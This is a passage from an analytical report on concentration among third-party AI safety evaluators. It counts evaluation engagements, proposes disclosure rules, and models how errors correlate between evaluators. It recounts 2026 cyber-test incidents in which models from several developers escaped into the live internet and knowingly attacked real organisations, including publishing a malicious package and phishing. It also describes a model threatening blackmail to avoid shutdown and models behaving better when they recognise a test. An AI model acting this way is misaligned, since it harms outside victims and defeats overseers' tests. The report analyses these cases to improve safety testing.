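Language skills are a similar case. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories they disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was the only member with a recorded role in checking the Kiswahili results, and it did not run a model. If Kenya had left, the exercise could have lost its best check on that language even though every member that ran a model remained.

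The joint tests show little about who can test an unreleased model. The first two used models whose weights were already public, so no developer had to grant special access, and the institutes had no release date to meet. An institute that ran those tests well might still lack the security clearance, private tests or spare staff to examine a frontier model in two weeks.

### A pilot count of two OpenAI models

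Recent releases give some idea of what a count of frontier engagements would involve. Developers released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026, including three from Google and two each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The pilot below covers two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. It follows these rules:

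- An engagement counts if OpenAI's system card names the evaluator, or if the evaluator describes access that ordinary users did not have.
- For GPT-6 Astra, the pilot uses the section headings of the OpenAI card up to the end of the chapter on monitorability, together with evaluators' own reports. It does not cover the later chapter on preparedness, where OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities.
- For GPT-6.2 Astra, it uses only evaluators' own reports. It leaves out GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released on the same day.
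- Alignment and monitorability (how easily overseers can detect a model's misbehaviour) count as two domains, because OpenAI gives them separate chapters.
- Biological capabilities and the safeguards against biological misuse count as one domain when the same evaluator tests both on the same model.
- Government institutes count. Embedded work does not, because it is probably a separate market.

The pilot did not examine the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google's four Gemini 4 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 or xAI's Grok 4.7.

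| Evaluator | Alignment | Monitorability | Biology | Cyber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | – | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 |
| SecureBio | – | – | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 2 |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

A dash means that the pilot found no engagement, not that none took place.

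The two cyber entries come from AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed and planted no weaknesses, so the models had to find one that the builders had not intended. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved Zero Energy. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear from the publication date whether OpenAI had the findings before it released either model, so these engagements may or may not have influenced a release decision.

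The timetable for SecureBio's work on the newer model is much clearer. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) dates first access to 26 October, preliminary findings to 30 October and the final report to 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio therefore had 15 business days, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra, but only six of them were available for testing the updated versions intended for launch, which OpenAI supplied on 6 November.

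OpenAI also changed its model before release in response to preliminary findings from one outside evaluator, SecureBio. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that screen biological content, an early version of the model rarely refused to help evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models tested this way had refused much more often. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all their safeguards in place had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway, but the change restored a second layer of defence.

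#### Why the pilot does not support an HHI

AISI has four of the seven engagements, but this is not a market share, because the pilot leaves out the chapters where evaluators of dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear. The section list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An organisation that tested both models in all three would have six engagements and replace AISI as the largest evaluator.

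Upper and lower bounds cannot be calculated either, because the number of unnamed engagements is unknown. The pilot also covers only one developer, so it cannot show whether several developers depend on the same supplier.

Because the list is so short, small changes in the counting rules have large effects. If alignment and monitorability were counted as one domain, AISI would have three engagements out of six. Excluding government institutes would leave three engagements, two by SecureBio and one by Apollo, and no cyber evaluator. Counting biological capabilities and safeguards separately for GPT-6.2 Astra would give SecureBio a third engagement.

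The counts by domain are more informative than the totals, though they need the same caution. Alignment is the only domain in the table with two evaluators. The table would list no one in cyber if AISI withdrew, and no one in biology if SecureBio did. OpenAI might still have substitutes, because AISI also tests biological capabilities and CAISI has tested OpenAI's models in both domains. The table suggests checking for substitutes in these two domains first, starting with whether CAISI had the time and access to test either model.

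### What developers would have to disclose

A reliable measure of supplier concentration requires better records from every frontier developer. As a starting point, *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation to propose a template covering six kinds of information: who the auditor is, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the resources and access available, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed it. The template is meant to help readers interpret an individual evaluation, but measuring concentration also requires knowing that the list of evaluations is complete, which a description of one evaluation can't show.

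For each engagement, a developer would need to disclose:

1. The evaluator's name and owner, and any organisation that supplied its test environment, tools or staff.
2. The exact model and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a capability test may cover both while a safeguard test covers only one.
3. The risk domain and the kind of test.
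4. Who designed the test, who ran it and who scored the results.
5. The dates of first access, of access to the version intended for release, and of the final result, as well as the number of staff days.
6. Who paid, including free computing and the original source of any money that came through a trust or another intermediary.
7. Whether the result informed the release decision. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card already separates evaluations used to assess capability levels from "additional informational assessments", which would let an analyst give them different weights.
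8. Any contract terms that limit publication or stop the evaluator from working for other developers.

For each model, the developer would also have to state the total number of outside engagements in each domain, counting those with unnamed evaluators and reporting zero where there were none. An analyst could then calculate bounds on concentration even if some names stayed secret. Reporting zeros would also help because, when a system card now mentions no outside testing for a danger, readers can't tell whether nobody outside tested for it or the developer chose not to mention it.

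Some developers will not want to name their evaluators, but an HHI can be calculated without names, using only information about which engagements had the same evaluator. A regulator or another trusted body could assign each evaluator a code for all developers to use in their system cards. The codes would have to be the same across companies, since an evaluator listed as "A" in OpenAI's card and "B" in Google's would be counted as two suppliers. Because each domain has only a few specialists, readers might soon guess which evaluator a code referred to, so the codes would protect contract details better than evaluators' identities.

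## The 2026 test failures at Irregular that affected four developers

The best evidence of what happens when a shared evaluator makes a mistake comes from cyber tests that Irregular ran in 2026. During the tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations because an evaluation environment that should have been closed had a live internet connection. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had confirmed a single issue behind all four developers' cases.

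### How the tests went wrong

Testing a model usually takes thousands of simulations over 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026). The failures occurred in one of Irregular's most sophisticated sets of tests, which measures whether a model can carry out a multi-stage cyberattack on its own. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular gave the model the name and internal addresses of a fictional target.

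Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. OpenAI (2026) says its models were also wrongly told that they had no internet access.

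Irregular also missed a little-known domain that matched the fictional company's name, although it normally checks that such names don't belong to a real company or website. Some models that had trouble with the simulated target found the real organisation online and attacked it instead. Irregular says the site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily have exploited it.

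Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different scenario. All three involved the live connection, but only one involved a matching name, so it does not explain the other two.

### What the models reached

The name clash involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

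In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

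OpenAI's model exploited a basic flaw in a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw, accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Gemini first guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional one in the test. It then searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to get into two more systems.

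Adding up these cases would probably overstate the number of organisations harmed. Irregular says that different models targeted the domain with the matching name and that the incident involved a few of its customers, so several developers probably counted the same victim. Irregular has not published a total.

### When it happened and who found it

The failures with known dates span about six months, from January to early July 2026. Anthropic said in July that its earliest case was from April, but in September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Google's tests took place in May, the date press reports often give for the failures as a whole. Meta's test took place in early July, and OpenAI gave no date for its test.

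Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident, its models' attack on Hugging Face, on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular, which had not known about the open connection.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and says it notified all the affected developers in late July. This timing fits Anthropic's account if Anthropic's warning led Irregular to check its work for other clients.

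Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the set of records containing the January case. The company found that set in August while preparing material for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cyber tests. It found no other cases as serious. The other developers have published less about how they searched, although Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity.

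### Four disclosures in seven weeks

| Developer | Known dates of tests | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 30 July; fourth case in September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | 5 August |
| Google | May | 18 September |

Anthropic published its findings three days after it notified Irregular, and OpenAI published its findings six days after Irregular notified it. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after news outlets had reported them. According to The News, The Information had described Meta's incident earlier on the day Meta confirmed it. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration and, in Fortune (2026), promised a full retrospective after its investigation.

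Google said it had not needed to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage, and Google informed the three companies. But Gemini had still entered their systems without permission, and a public statement in July would have shown that the supplier's fault extended to a fourth developer.

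The separate announcements made it hard for outsiders to see the extent of the problem. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta about its containment, its monitoring and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards. Those are fair questions because a developer remains responsible for its model when someone else tests it. But answers from Meta alone could not show how many other developers Irregular's error had affected.

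### Two separate incidents

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of OpenAI's own test environment, whereas at Irregular the connection was already open. A developer that replaced Irregular with its own team would therefore still face the risk of escapes.

The UK AI Security Institute had a different kind of failure in tests that began on 25 July. It deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It listed the simulated networks they could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's model.

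In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) describes more serious behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. The institute's investigation found that no harm had occurred.

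An organisation with public funding and its own technical staff had also lost control of a cyber test, and the failure affected more than one developer. However, the organisation's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and the organisation contained the activity within about an hour. The known cases at Irregular began in January, and nobody noticed them until July.

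### Irregular's explanations

On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had experienced the same problem. It said its investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues". Irregular later said it had told all the affected developers in late July, so it must have known about Google when it answered Martin. Confidentiality may have prevented it from naming a client, but its answer left the public with incomplete information for another six weeks.

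Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This reduces the danger, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. If so, tests without it may underestimate what a model could do.

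Irregular's August account added little to what developers had already disclosed. The company wrote that the issue came from one evaluation scenario and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents involved three scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's article *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

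Woodward also pointed out that Irregular gave three different explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test is designed. One of Irregular's proposed remedies, checking names again before each run, would fix only the last. He added that the report contained no dates or criteria that would let outsiders check whether Irregular had improved.

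Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave a simpler explanation at a Bloomberg event in London on 3 November. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that he blamed human error and time pressure, and said Irregular had not set up the isolation controls as intended. He said Irregular solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened", presumably meaning the day it learned of the problem, since the known cases span several months.

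Irregular had promised a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and OpenAI had said it would take part. On the day of Lahav's appearance, EconoTimes reported that the paper still had no publication date. Without it or an equally detailed technical account, other evaluators can't tell whether Irregular repeated one wrong setting or had a deeper weakness in how it approved environments.

### What Anthropic changed

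Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. External tests had resumed by 31 August under new practices. Anthropic had asked every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt these practices.

Under these practices, evaluators check before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, unless Anthropic has agreed to an exception. Before the real tests, they also have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that the task can be solved. In each prompt, they must specify what the model may attack and tell it not to use the internet, rather than just telling it that there is no connection. During the test, a monitor must end any run that goes out of bounds.

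Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of records. A developer could have adopted better checks without changing its supplier.

Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four cases, initially for eight weeks. METR has access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The investigation should provide a check on Anthropic's account, but it relies on another evaluator that several developers share.

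### Did concentration cause the harm?

Irregular's error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models' alignment. In September, it revised this view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been too willing to cause harm to finish the task.

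The evidence against Mythos 5 was particularly strong. Anthropic reran parts of the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model still took offensive actions, stopping only when the signs were unambiguous. In a separate simulated test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these rates apply outside a simulation.

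A model that stops in one run may continue in the next. When Anthropic reran the incident in which its research model had stopped, the model kept attacking on most attempts. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three cases is encouraging, but three cases don't show that it would stop reliably.

The harm therefore resulted from an open connection, weak checks by both the evaluator and the developers, and models that attacked too readily. All three could also occur in a market with many evaluators. Concentration let one supplier's error affect four developers, which makes this a common-cause failure.

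The chance of a fault is separate from how far it spreads. Suppose every supplier has a 10% chance of a fault in a given year, and a fault affects all its clients. If four developers share one supplier, they have a 10% chance of all being affected and a 90% chance of none being affected.

If each developer has a different supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The chance that all four are affected is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

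| Developers affected | One shared supplier | Four independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 65.61% |
| 1 | 0% | 29.16% |
| 2 | 0% | 4.86% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.36% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Expected number | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If each supplier has a 10% chance of failing, the expected number of developers affected is 0.4, whether four developers share one supplier (10% of four) or each uses a different one (four times 10% of one). On these assumptions, sharing a supplier makes failures less frequent but larger, and does not increase the average number affected.

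The better arrangement depends on the kind of harm. If a single escaped model could cause a disaster, using four suppliers would be worse, because the chance of at least one fault rises from 10% to 34%. Relying on one supplier is worse if losing several developers' tests at once does much more harm than losing them at different times. For example, if the harm equals the square of the number of developers affected, the expected harm is 1.6 with one supplier and 0.52 with four.

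The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure can't be worked out from the Irregular case. A more experienced supplier might be less likely to have a fault than each of four newcomers, in which case sharing it would reduce the average harm. But a busy supplier might make more mistakes, and Lahav blamed time pressure.

A fault also doesn't automatically harm every client. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer whose model goes through 10,000 simulations has a 63% chance of at least one incident. Including that chance in the calculation above would lower the expected number of developers affected from 0.4 to about 0.25 in both markets.

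### Repair, learning and lost testing capacity

A shared supplier can repair a fault for all its clients at once. When a faulty file at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted Uber, ChatGPT and many other services, Cloudflare's engineers restored them all within about six hours, according to Sims's *And so this is how a tiny Cloudflare update broke huge chunks*. Irregular also fixed its problem quickly once it knew about it. But Cloudflare's customers noticed the outage immediately, while an evaluation with an open connection can appear to run normally.

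Developers that share a supplier can also find faults sooner, if they check its work. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance per month of finding a fault that affects it. A developer with its own supplier would take five months on average to find the fault. If four developers share a supplier, check independently and immediately report what they find, the chance that at least one finds it is 59% per month, and the average wait falls to about 1.7 months. With the same 10% chance of a fault, the four developers' total expected exposure falls from 2 developer-months to about 0.7.

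The Irregular case shows that sharing a supplier can help developers learn of faults sooner, but also that they can easily lose this advantage. Anthropic's discovery reached OpenAI within five days, which would have been much less likely if they had used unrelated suppliers. But in the preceding months, neither the four developers nor Irregular, which could see work for all of them, had found the fault.

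Legal concerns also slowed the sharing of evidence. Globes' *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם* describes how each developer investigated its own part of the incident while lawyers for all sides considered whether Irregular could share records of the models' reasoning. Irregular now wants arrangements for sharing evidence in place before an incident. These would be especially useful in a concentrated market, where a single supplier may hold evidence that several developers need.

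The clearest drawback of concentration is the loss of testing capacity when a supplier has a fault. When Irregular paused its affected evaluations, the pause could disrupt testing for all its clients at once. If capacity were split equally among four suppliers, a fault at one would leave three-quarters of it available.

Even this benefit depends on how developers respond. Anthropic paused all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, so a ready substitute for Irregular could not have run them during the pause. The UK institute, one of the most plausible substitutes, also stopped its related tests on 28 July, the day after Anthropic notified Irregular. Anthropic's account does not mention any release delayed by its pause, so there is stronger evidence that capacity was lost than that the loss changed a release decision.

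## When different evaluators use the same methods and tools

If the four developers had each used a different supplier instead of Irregular, an error in a tool that all four suppliers used could still have affected every developer. Suppose five evaluators each report that a model can't write a working attack on a certain kind of software. If they all used a program that stopped every attempt too early, the five reports contain the same mistake and give the developer little more evidence than one report would. Market shares can't reveal this problem, because they show who ran each test but not which methods and tools they used.

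The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways for an outsider to check a developer's result. In replication testing, the outsider reruns the developer's test, sometimes with identical prompts and scoring, which can uncover mistakes in how the developer carried it out. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses a different method, which can also show that the original test was poor. An evaluator that copies another's method can only replicate the other's result, but it adds as much to a count of evaluators as one with its own method.

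### Software, tasks and test networks

Testing software gives a model its instructions and tools, records what it does and often scores the result. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a free framework for this called Inspect. Several evaluators probably use it, since writing their own would take time and money, but this is a guess unless they name the software they used. The government institutes' third joint exercise is better evidence of a shared platform, because Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system. If that system had cut off long answers, it would have distorted the results for both countries' tasks.

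Software can also spread an unsuitable setting. The Forum gives the example of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Its effect on a result may become apparent only when someone else repeats the test, but repeating the test won't reveal the problem if every evaluator keeps the same default.

Evaluators that share tasks also share any errors in the answer key and any leaks of those tasks into training data. The institutes' first joint exercise, for example, used three common benchmarks. A shared task can also measure the wrong thing, so evaluators could all run it perfectly and still be wrong about the danger. The Forum warns that a capture-the-flag exercise may test skill at puzzles instead of real attacks, and that a biological test may measure general knowledge of microbiology.

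Cyber ranges, the simulated networks that models attack, are expensive to build, so evaluators have a reason to share them. One range can serve several developers, as Irregular's faulty scenario did, but sharing between evaluators is only suspected. If two evaluators rented the same range and it had an accidental shortcut to the target, both would overestimate the model's skill.

### AI models as graders

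Evaluators often use an AI model to grade answers that a simple program can't check. In the institutes' third exercise, some grading models disagreed with human reviewers far more often than others did, so the choice of grader could change the results considerably. Institutes that used the same grader would have agreed with each other more often, whether or not its grades were right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an error that evaluators would share if they used the same model as a grader. The researchers had leading models judge other models' answers and compared their grades with the correct ones. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

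A new frontier model may be better than every available grader, so evaluators that share a grader could all underestimate it. If they underestimate its dangerous capabilities, the developer might release it with too few safeguards. A marking guide written by experts should reduce the problem, because the grader would not have to work out the answer itself.

### Threat assumptions and staff

Before choosing a test, evaluators have to decide who might misuse the model and what currently stops that person. The Forum describes a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts identify the abilities someone would need to make a biological weapon. A third party may then check whether the developer's tests measure those abilities. If the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, every evaluator that accepts their choice will focus on the wrong abilities. The Forum's account shows how an assumption can pass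 from a developer to an evaluator, but it doesn't show that several evaluators have adopted the same wrong one.

Evaluators may also share assumptions because their staff learned the work in the same place. Bak-Coleman identifies a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Another researcher advised OpenAI on the risks of persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman treats these cases as conflicts of interest, but these ties could also spread errors without any favouritism. People who worked on safety at one developer may have learned to look for the same dangers and dismiss the same warning signs.

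Former insiders may also know best where a developer's tests are weak. Neither of Bak-Coleman's cases shows that METR and Transluce made the same mistake, so shared error from this source is also only suspected.

### The effective number of independent estimates

A statistical formula shows how much evidence is lost when evaluators tend to make the same errors. Suppose n evaluators estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model succeeds at a certain attack. The error in each estimate has variance σ², which measures how widely the errors spread, and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, their errors rise and fall together exactly.

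The average of the n estimates has this variance:

Variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

Effective number of independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five evaluators with ρ = 0.5, this is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7. With ρ = 0.2, it is 2.8. This differs from the effective number of evaluators derived from the HHI, which depends only on how the evaluators divide the work.

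| Number of evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | None | 5 | 2 |

Any number of evaluators is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ ρ independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, even a hundred would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two. For a group of five, doubling the number of evaluators would add the equivalent of only 0.15 independent evaluators, while reducing ρ from 0.5 to 0.2 would add 1.1.

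The formula assumes that all the estimates are equally precise and weighted equally. It also uses a single correlation, which can hide a cluster. Suppose three of five evaluators always make identical errors and the other two are independent of everyone. The average correlation is 0.3, which gives an effective number of 2.3. A reader who knew about the cluster could count its three members as one and have three independent estimates.

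A more serious limitation is that correlation doesn't capture constant errors. If every evaluator detects only 70% of a model's successful attacks, their average count will be too low however many evaluators there are. The measured correlation between their errors could still be zero, because it reflects only how each evaluator's errors vary around their usual level.

Many evaluations test a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose the model has the ability and each of two evaluators has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%.

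### How often AI graders make the same errors

The best measurements of ρ come from AI models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gave almost the same figure.

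All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they had erred independently. When they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been about 94% accurate.

Judges can make errors on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty alone explains little of the original correlation. But an "error" here means disagreeing with most of the annotators, and the annotators disagreed among themselves on many of the questions.

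More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made by giving five open-weight models two styles of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they came from three different companies, together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

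Using judges from different companies may add little independence. Frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% of the three strongest judges. An evaluator that wants the most accurate verdict may reasonably use those three, but it shouldn't present their agreement as three independent confirmations.

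Changing the type of AI grader may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places. The study tested only two decision models and could not identify the cause. Possible explanations include similar training, overly literal reading and unwritten marking conventions.

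These figures apply to AI graders. Evaluators also use human experts and simple programs to score tests, so the correlation between whole organisations could be much lower. It could also be higher if the organisations share tasks and threat assumptions as well as graders.

### Measuring the correlation between evaluators

A regulator or research group could estimate ρ for evaluators by having several of them test the same model on cases with known answers, without seeing one another's results. In cyber, the organisers could hide flaws in programs and ask the evaluators whether the model can exploit each one. The organisers would first have to establish the right answers, for example by giving the model far more attempts than an ordinary evaluation allows. For deception, they could train some versions of a model to hide a particular behaviour and leave others unchanged.

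Suppose evaluators A and B each give the wrong answer in 20 of 100 cases, and both are wrong in 12 of them. Independent errors would coincide in about four cases. The correlation is:

ρ = (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

With five evaluators, the organisers would calculate this for all ten pairs and take the average. They should also group the cases by difficulty, as Kohli did. A few mistakes in the answer key would probably have little effect on the result. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately changed up to 10% of their reference answers, their estimate of ρ rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

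The number of cases matters more, because with only 20 cases and the same error rate, one extra shared error would raise the estimate for a pair by about 0.3. Evaluators can't carry out 100 full assessments of a frontier model, so the study would need short cases, and its result might not apply to tests that take weeks. Organisers would also need to include cases that call for different methods, because evaluators would otherwise seem more alike than they are.

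The government institutes' joint exercises are the nearest existing model, but the institutes agreed on the tests, so matching results would not show whether the design was sound. Differing results could come from the settings, the language or the grader. A future exercise could help settle this by adding a separate blind stage, with answers known only to the organisers.

Disagreements in real evaluations could also provide useful evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks developers to let embedded evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the developer's staff. These reports would help readers find errors that one evaluator made and another avoided, but would be less useful for finding shared errors, because the evaluators would have no disagreement to report.

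### Shared weaknesses in tests of behaviour

Shared tests of how a model tends to behave can lead evaluators to overstate or understate the danger. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. A control might repeat the scenario without the instruction that researchers suspect of causing the behaviour. Without such a control, a model that is following instructions can appear to be scheming, and every evaluator that uses the same format may overstate the danger.

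In one Anthropic study, models read emails showing that a fictional user planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that the team had kept removing the model's other options until the harmful one was the best one left. As with Apollo's nudged models, the result does not show how often models would behave this way in normal use.

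Other researchers objected that the criticism does not apply to the whole field, and the institute agreed. It said a study led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had a strong control condition. But the problem extends beyond research on scheming. Researchers from the institute and the University of Oxford reviewed 445 AI evaluations and found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported.

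Models that recognise tests and behave better in them produce the opposite error. Apollo Research (2026) calls the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness and considers it a side effect of the general reasoning skills that models develop in training. If so, newer models will probably be better at it. Apollo warns that evaluation awareness could undermine the assessments required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

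Hiring more evaluators does not solve this problem, because they all test the same model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. Five evaluators each run 1,000 trials in similar fictional companies, where the email inboxes contain little except the material for a dilemma. If the model recognises every trial as a test, each evaluator will report a misbehaviour rate of about 1%. More trials would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. The formula would not reveal the problem either, because the error is nearly the same for every evaluator.

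Even a model that doesn't recognise a test may behave differently outside it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test.

Evaluators need at least one source of evidence that does not depend on a staged scenario. METR's planned review of OpenAI's monitoring records could provide it, because the records include what models did during real work. Analyzing a model's inner workings might also reveal that it treats a scenario as a test. Monitors miss some events, and researchers may misread a model's internal signals, but neither method is likely to fail because a detail in a staged scenario, such as an inbox, is unconvincing.

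### The case for sharing

Despite these risks, evaluators have good reasons to share tools. If one evaluator tests a model from OpenAI and another uses a different test on a model from Google, a reader can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the tests. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

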